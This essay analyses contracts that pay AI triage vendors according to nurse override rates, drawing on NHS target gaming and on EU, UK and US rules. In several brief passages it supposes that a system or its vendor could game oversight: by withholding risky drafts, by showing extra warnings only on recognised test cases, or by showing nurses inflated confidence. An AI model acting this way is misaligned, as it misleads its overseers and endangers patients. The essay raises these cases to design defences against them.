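In the early 2000s the English NHS set targets for hospitals and ambulance services and published star ratings that embarrassed those that missed their targets. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and emergency departments had to deal with every patient within four hours. Managers stood to lose reputation more than fees, but the schemes created the same sharp difference between just meeting a target and just missing it.

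A threshold can rank services badly even if everyone is honest. Suppose one emergency department keeps every patient waiting three hours and 55 minutes. Another sees 94% of its patients after one hour and the rest after five. The average wait at the second is about an hour and a quarter, but only the first meets the target.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence that managers had gamed the targets. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some of their response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of seeing them within four hours (also described in *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care*). An ambulance waiting outside can't answer another call, so a hospital could meet its own target by making it harder for the ambulance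 service to meet its target.

But ambulances probably also got faster. England met its target, while the other countries of the United Kingdom, which had a similar target but no star ratings, missed theirs by wide margins. Wales set its service an easier target and still missed it. Some English response times were false, so the comparison overstates the improvement, but the falsification would have to be extensive to explain the whole gap.

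Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), examined the four-hour target with data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. Waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006. They also looked for the harmful side effects critics had predicted and found no evidence of any of them.

This is the best evidence in the literature of a target working without much gaming, and it covers every hospital trust, whereas stories about ambulance queues may come from a few bad ones. However, the target applied to all trusts at once, so no English hospital could serve as a comparison, and the NHS also received a lot of extra money in these years. A study of hospital data also can't find distortions that the data don't record. If a department started timing waits when patients came through the door, a patient in an ambulance outside wouldn't appear to be waiting.

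New Zealand's experience suggests that such distortions can stay hidden for years. It set a six-hour target for emergency department stays, and evidence of gaming emerged only years later. In at least four health districts, staff had recorded stays as over while patients were still there, or recorded patients as moved to short-stay units that existed only in name.

If a vendor's bonus depends on keeping overrides under 10% and the rate stands at 9.9% in the last week of the month, the vendor could withhold its riskiest drafts.

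### Schemes that changed very little

Much of the research finds neither large benefits nor serious harm. In *Can you get what you pay for?*, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal compared medical groups that contracted with a large American health insurer with a control group, before and after the insurer introduced payment by results. They looked at both rewarded and unrewarded kinds of care, since doctors might have neglected the unrewarded kinds to improve the rewarded ones. They found no major improvement and no notable disruption.

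Payment by results for addiction treatment has a poorer record. *Drug treatment service procurement*, a review of how governments buy such treatment, reports that paying this way didn't improve recovery. Clients waited longer and fewer completed their treatment. More clients stayed abstinent during treatment, so a buyer who measured only that would have judged the scheme a success.

Gaming can go unreported because nobody has checked for it, so a lack of reports doesn't show that it is uncommon. Researchers had checked only eight of the 17 payment schemes in *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health* for gaming or selection of any kind. Most of the schemes had measured whether staff followed the right procedures, but only five had measured whether patients got better.

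Gaming probably depends more on opportunity than on the money at stake. Job-training centres gamed a modest budget award, while hospitals facing half a billion dollars in penalties may hardly have responded. Maine's clinicians reported their own results, and the training centres worked with the rules every day. An AI vendor that designs the screen, sets the threshold for drafting and keeps the log would have more opportunity than either.

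### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A doctor who games a target has to do it patient by patient, and the doctor in the next practice may refuse to, which limits the damage. In Scotland, 916 practices each made their own decisions, and together they moved the exclusion rate by a fraction of a percentage point. With one update, a software vendor can change how its system treats every patient. If the update lowers the imaginary hospital's override rate from 10% to 9%, the vendor earns another $2,000 a month from the day of release, and the same amount from every other hospital with the same contract and number of patients.

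Vendors can also update their systems faster than buyers can detect gaming. The Department of Labor took years to discover how training centres were gaming its measures. Cursor, whose coding tools learned from users' acceptances, could release a new version every few hours.

Professional conscience may be weaker at AI vendors too. Scottish doctors met the patients they treated beyond what the NHS paid for, but the engineers who adjust a triage system's settings will never see the man with indigestion. They may sincerely believe that a lower override rate means a better product.

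In other respects, though, software is far easier to investigate. Lu had to infer misreporting in Maine from a statistical model, and Lu and Ma had to compare two sets of old records. A triage system can store every draft, the version that produced it, what the nurse saw and how long she took to respond. Investigators can't ask a Maine clinician to treat the same client again without the contract, but a hospital can run last year's version and this year's on the same thousand patients. If the new version leaves more forms blank or shows fewer warnings, the hospital will be able to see that within an afternoon.

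The hospital still can't tell from the logs which drafts were right. And it can make the comparison only if someone has kept the old version and the vendor lets it run that version.

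## Contract terms that make suppression unprofitable

To find out which drafts were right, the hospital has to pay someone to judge some of the cases again. Once it has those judgments, it can write a contract under which the vendor gains little or nothing by discouraging overrides.

### Paying on a blind sample

Suppose the hospital picks 400 of the month's 10,000 drafts at random. For each one, a senior nurse assesses the patient without seeing the draft or the first nurse's decision. Each sampled draft represents 25 drafts, so the hospital replaces the $20 charge per override with a $500 deduction for each wrong draft in the sample.

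The table applies this to the two cases that produce the same override charge, where either the vendor halves the system's errors or the nurses become half as vigilant. It also shows what the hospital would find if it checked 400 accepted drafts instead of counting overrides.

| | Fee under the override charge | Missed errors in 400 accepted drafts | Wrong drafts in 400 drafts of all kinds | Fee under the blind sample |
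|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $80,400 | about 9 | 40 | $80,000 |
| Errors halve | $88,200 | about 4 | 20 | $90,000 |
| Vigilance halves | $88,400 | about 25 | 40 | $80,000 |

Under the blind sample, the vendor earns $10,000 for halving its errors and nothing when a nurse is too tired to override the system. It can no longer raise its fee by hiding the "change" button, removing a warning or proposing whatever level the nurse tends to favour.

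The sample of accepted drafts is more useful for protecting patients than for setting the fee. When errors halve, 100 of the 9,410 accepted drafts contain missed errors. When vigilance halves, 600 of 9,420 do. The hospital wants to know about all 600, but some may be due to its own staffing.

Thirteen extra assessments a day would take about 33 hours a month at five minutes each. If a senior nurse costs $60 an hour, that is about $2,000, or 2% of the full fee. The hospital could save money by having the nurse judge from the written record, but the record may not mention that a man with "indigestion" was grey and sweating. She might then agree with a draft that she would have changed at the bedside.

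Chance also affects the fee. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the number of wrong drafts in the sample will typically differ from 40 by about six, which changes the fee by $3,000. Averaging over a year reduces this to less than $900 a month, so the hospital might settle the deductions annually.

The vendor can still try to game the sample. If the vendor knows which patients will be sampled, it can have the system take more care over them, so the hospital should draw the sample after the system has produced its drafts. The sample should include forms the system left blank, or the vendor will gain by withholding doubtful drafts. If the same three senior nurses judge every sample, the vendor can train its system to predict their verdicts. Rotating the nurses helps, as does withholding their individual verdicts, but withholding verdicts means the vendor learns less about its mistakes.

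### Inserting cases with known answers

The hospital could also test directly how well nurses catch errors. Each month it might add 50 cases whose correct level it already knows and attach a deliberately wrong draft to each. If nurses correct 40 of them, they are probably catching between 66% and 90% of such errors.

That range is wide, but it makes the override rate much easier to interpret. If the override rate is 5.8% and nurses change 2% of correct drafts, the range implies that the system's error rate is between about 4% and 6%. If the nurses had corrected only 20 of the 50, the error rate would be between about 7% and 16%. A vendor that lowered the override rate by making nurses less careful would therefore have trouble presenting the change as an improvement.

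The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist from the UK's data regulator, suggests something similar called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful. This is easier with insurance claims or scans than with triage, because a hospital can't put a fictional patient in the waiting room and shouldn't assign the wrong triage level to a real one. It could use training exercises, but nurses would know they were being tested and would probably check more carefully than usual.

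The results also depend on which errors the hospital inserts. If it uses obvious ones, it will overestimate how many subtle ones the nurses catch. A vendor that can recognise the test cases could show extra warnings on them, and a model that had learned to seek reward might do so without anyone telling it to. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a White House memo on how US agencies should buy AI, addresses the same risk in independent evaluations. It says that the test data should be as similar as possible to real data and that the vendor shouldn't have access to it.

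These cases measure the nurses, so they are a poor basis for the vendor's fee on their own. They are best used to check whether the override rate still means what it did when the parties signed the contract.

### Paying for justified referrals

If blank forms earn nothing, the vendor will show some drafts it should have withheld. But a fee for every blank form would let the vendor make money by leaving easy work to the nurse. A contract could instead pay only for justified referrals, where the system leaves the form blank and its draft would have been wrong.

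The system records a hidden draft whenever it refers a patient, so that blind reviewers can check whether the draft was wrong. Suppose the vendor earns $10 for a right draft, loses $10 for a wrong one, and earns $5 for a referral if the reviewers find the hidden draft wrong, but nothing otherwise. If a draft has a chance p of being right, showing it earns 20p − 10 dollars on average, and referring the patient earns 5(1 − p). The vendor therefore earns more by referring the patient when p is below 60%. The hospital can raise this threshold by paying more for justified referrals or deducting more for wrong drafts.

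This stops the vendor from profiting by withholding drafts that are probably right but that nurses often dispute. However, the vendor would now profit from recording bad hidden drafts, because once the system has decided to refer a patient, the vendor earns $5 if the hidden draft is wrong and nothing if it is right.

The hospital could prevent this by producing the hidden drafts itself, using the same version of the system with referrals switched off. Or it could count a referral as justified when two blind reviewers disagree about the patient. That requires a second assessment, and it rewards referrals of patients who are hard for nurses to assess, who may not be the ones who are hard for the system.

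### Scoring stated confidence

A deduction based on the Brier score gives the vendor a reason to have its system state its confidence honestly. But it is unlikely to work if the hospital also keeps the override charge.

Suppose 90% of drafts are right, but the vendor labels every draft 95% likely to be right. If the hospital deducts $20 times the Brier score for each draft, this exaggeration costs the vendor $500 a month. If nurses also change 200 fewer drafts because of the higher labels, the vendor saves $4,000 in override charges. To make the exaggeration unprofitable, the hospital would have to multiply the deduction by more than eight, or it could drop the override charge.

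The hospital also has to score the label the nurse saw. Otherwise the vendor could report an honest 70% to the auditor while showing the nurse a reassuring green tick. Someone also has to teach nurses what the labels mean, because an honest 70% doesn't help if the nurse reads it as a pass mark.

### Keeping the logs out of the vendor's hands

A vendor that keeps the only log can undercount overrides by recording a change as a "refinement" or by ending the counting period before a doctor revises the triage level. The contract can prevent this by having the hospital or a third party hold the record. Mayer Brown suggests that buyers get access to logs, decision traces, the system's instructions, and the version of the model that produced each output. The firm also advises buyers to specify how long records must be kept and to keep access for a period after the contract ends. For triage, the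 log should also show what was on the nurse's screen, including any warnings, and when the nurse saved the form.

The disadvantages of an outside record-keeper are that another organisation may hold sensitive patient data, and that the vendor may object to revealing how its system works. The record-keeper can also store only what the software sends it, so if the vendor's software determines what counts as a change, the records will follow the vendor's definition. It is safer for the hospital's own patient-record system to save the draft and every later level. The hospital should also choose and pay the record-keeper, because one that depends on the vendor for business may not want to displease it.

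Good logs make an audit possible, and auditors may learn from them why nurses started missing more errors. For instance, the vendor might have removed a warning that same week.

### Investigating unusual override rates

The hospital can use the override rate to trigger investigations instead of to set the vendor's pay. Suppose the rate is normally 9.8%, and the contract requires an investigation whenever it falls below 8% or rises above 12%. With 10,000 drafts a month, chance alone would typically move the rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so a rate outside that range would usually mean that something had changed.

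If either errors or vigilance halved, the override rate would fall below 6% and set off the alarm. A check of 400 accepted drafts would then show which had fallen. A rise to 13% might mean that the system had got worse, or that the hospital had changed its guidelines without telling the vendor.

This costs little, because the hospital does most of the expensive checking only after an alarm. It is weakest against slow changes. If the parties reset the range around the latest rate every quarter, the rate could fall by half a point each time without ever leaving the range. Mayer Brown recommends that contracts with performance pay define the baseline and the events that justify resetting it. The hospital could also require a blind sample before each reset.

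The alarm might also lead a vendor that dislikes investigations to leave a few obvious errors unfixed so that the override rate stays above 8%. To avoid this, the hospital shouldn't impose an automatic penalty for leaving the range, and it should pay for any investigation.

### Recording overrides without paying on them

The most direct remedy is to stop basing the fee on overrides but keep recording them. The hospital then pays the same amount whether or not a nurse changes a draft, so neither it nor the vendor gains financially from her choice.

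Overrides are still useful when payment doesn't depend on them. In its checklist, the ICO tells organisations to log each one with the reviewer's reasons, and a list of 1,000 disputed drafts is a good place to look for faults in the system. The log may even become more complete, just as radiologists at Lahey Hospital reported far more discrepancies once their department stopped scoring them.

If the hospital pays a flat fee, the vendor earns nothing extra for better drafts. The hospital can restore that incentive with a blind sample, though this requires extra assessments. A smaller hospital might reasonably accept a flat fee and rely on the threat of changing vendors.

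That threat can restore the vendor's incentive to suppress overrides, with the reward coming at renewal, if the hospital's purchasing manager considers the override rate when deciding whether to renew. The manager should therefore compare vendors on audited errors, even if the override rate is easier to present.

### How large a penalty has to be

Some buyers will want to keep paying on overrides because they are cheap to count. They then need a penalty large enough to deter gaming. Let G be the vendor's monthly gain from gaming, q the chance that the hospital catches it in a given month, and F what the vendor loses if caught. Gaming earns the vendor G − qF on average, so it is unprofitable only if:

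qF > G, or F > G/q

Suppose the vendor redesigns the screen and nurses become half as vigilant. Its fee under the override charge rises by $8,000. Each month, there is a one-in-four chance that the hospital audits 400 accepted drafts, and it investigates if it finds 18 or more missed errors. An audit would catch this drop about 95% of the time. If nothing had changed, fewer than one audit in 200 would lead to an investigation.

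So q is 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24, and the penalty has to exceed about $34,000, which is 42% of an ordinary month's fee. WISeR's quality adjustment reportedly imposes a cut of at most 10%. A cut of that size would be about $8,000 here and would deter only gaming worth less than about $1,900 a month.

The real penalty would probably need to be larger, because an audit shows only that nurses missed more errors. The vendor can reply that the hospital was short of staff, which may be true. If the hospital can prove the vendor was responsible in only half the cases it detects, the penalty has to exceed about $67,000.

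Smaller manipulations can require even larger penalties. If the share of errors that nurses catch falls from 80% to 70%, the vendor gains only $2,000 a month, but a sample of 400 would contain about 13 missed errors and reach the threshold of 18 only about 11% of the time. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed about $73,000, even if the hospital could always prove who was responsible. Pooling the samples works better. Twelve monthly audits would contain about 106 missed errors if nothing had changed and 158 if the share caught had fallen to 70%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

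Vendors may refuse to sign a contract with a very large penalty, and a court may decline to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the harm. The hospital can instead audit every month, which costs about $1,500 a month more in nurses' time. This lowers the required penalty for halved vigilance to about $8,400 if the hospital can prove responsibility. Cutting the override charge from $20 to $5 lowers the required penalty by as much as monthly audits do and costs nothing to administer.

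All of this assumes that the vendor knows it is gaming the override rate. If its model has drifted towards drafts that nurses find persuasive, the vendor may never have weighed the penalty against the gain. A penalty could still help by giving the vendor a reason to look for such drift.

### When the judges are unreliable

Blind reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 10% of both correct and incorrect drafts. The audit of 400 accepted drafts would report about 43 missed errors instead of 4 if the system's errors had halved, and 60 instead of 25 if vigilance had halved. The hospital could still tell the two cases apart, but most of the reported errors would be the reviewer's own mistakes.

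If their mistakes were independent, three reviewers who decide by majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the audit would report about 15 and 35. Using three reviewers triples the cost, though, and their mistakes may not be independent. If all three forget the pulse oximeter's bias on darker skin, they will all approve the same bad draft.

When experts disagree because more than one answer is defensible, the hospital shouldn't treat one reviewer's opinion as the truth. It could count a draft as wrong only if none of three reviewers chose the draft's level, or if that level differs from their middle choice by at least two levels. This rule would miss some real errors, but the hospital wouldn't charge the vendor for ordinary differences of opinion.

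Even a noisy blind review gives the vendor much less to exploit than an override rate does. The reviewer hasn't seen the draft, so the vendor can't influence her with a persuasive explanation or an awkward form. Her mistakes do make the fee less precise.

Outcomes can also arrive late. A bank may not know for years whether an AI-drafted loan decision was right, and Medicare's recovery auditors kept losing appeals long after they had made their findings. A buyer can hold back part of the fee, say 20%, and settle it when the results arrive. This is hard on small vendors that need the cash. It also doesn't help much in triage, where a patient may do well because the nurse corrected the AI's draft. Blind review soon after the decision works better there, though it gives an opinion rather than an outcome.

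### What the EU AI Act requires

Several of the rules described below would affect how a contract works when the vendor's fee depends on overrides, though none appears to deal specifically with such fees.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that disciplined nurses for overriding a system too often would have trouble arguing that the nurses had that authority.

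The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage. It set a later start date, 2 August 2028, for AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as some medical devices.

If a vendor puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Such systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case if they are intended for public authorities. A private hospital that installs a triage system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties applying, so it may want to write the protections into its contract now.

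### What the UK regulator expects

UK data-protection law requires extra safeguards for significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. A hospital or employer can avoid those safeguards by having a person make the decision, but only if that person actually makes it.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making, sets out the tests for human involvement. The reviewer should consider the relevant information, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. So a blind sample can't replace the nurse who reviews each draft, although it is useful for setting a fee.

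In ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator treats job rejections as solely automated if software marks weak candidates red and a manager just clicks to reject them all. A vendor clause that encourages this sort of clicking could leave the buyer with legal duties it thought it had avoided.

The ICO has come closest to addressing the payment problem in its older advice about staff, which doesn't cover the vendor's incentives. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator said reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system. It also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they made a genuine assessment. In another old post, the ICO told organisations to give staff the "authority, incentives and support" to override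 when necessary.

The current guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice.

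### What US government buyers require

OMB's memo encourages federal agencies to use performance incentives, but they must first consider whether the measures are "correctly tied to desired business and mission outcomes" and whether they can measure the system's initial performance. The memo doesn't forbid paying vendors based on overrides, but an agency that wanted to do so would have to explain why fewer overrides meant better decisions.

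The memo also requires contracts to let agencies monitor and evaluate systems regularly, for example every three or six months. It encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or go back to the old one if the new one falls short. This would help a buyer that suspected that an update had made reviewers less careful. The memo covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from about the end of September 2025, but not national security systems.

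GAO found that the agencies it examined weren't yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so one agency might not learn of another's bad experience with an override clause.

The newest federal rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases in which a large language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. GSA can use the clause as policy while it prepares a formal regulation.

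Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the model "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". For a vendor paid on acceptance, this contractual duty works against the fee's incentive to hide uncertainty. But the duty is loosely worded, and a model could meet it with a vague disclaimer that reviewers learn to ignore. Scoring the model's stated confidence would be a stricter test.

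The clause also lets the government run its own automated assessments of the model, including for truthfulness, and suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes outputs noticeably less truthful or weakens safeguards. In the deterrence condition, the assessments increase q because the government can find problems without the vendor's help, and the power to suspend increases F because a suspension could cost the vendor far more than a month's bonus.

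California has similar rules for the generative AI it buys. Its *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology* tells contract managers to keep checking for inaccurate outputs and whether human action is needed. Vendors must report any generative AI they add or modify after winning the contract. The page doesn't discuss how to pay vendors.

### State laws on insurers and reviewers' pay

State insurance laws focus more on who can refuse treatment than on how insurers pay AI vendors. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed physicians and other qualified health professionals. An insurer's AI can help, but it can't refuse care as medically unnecessary by itself or rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law doesn't regulate what the insurer pays the AI's vendor.

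Rules on reviewers' pay are older than modern AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has drafted a model state law on reviewing requests for treatment, under which reviewers' pay should not depend on the number or type of refusals they issue. A federal rule similarly bars employers' health plans from basing the hiring, pay or promotion of people who decide claims on how likely they are to support refusals. States adopt and amend their own versions of the model law, so an insurer would need to check the current text in each state where it operates.

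These rules address the danger of doctors earning more by refusing treatment. They apply less clearly to AI vendors. Suppose an insurer's system suggests refusing a treatment, and the vendor loses $20 if the physician approves it. The physician's salary doesn't change, so the insurer may comply with a rule about reviewers' pay. But the vendor, which designs the screen the physician uses, earns more when the physician accepts the suggested refusal.
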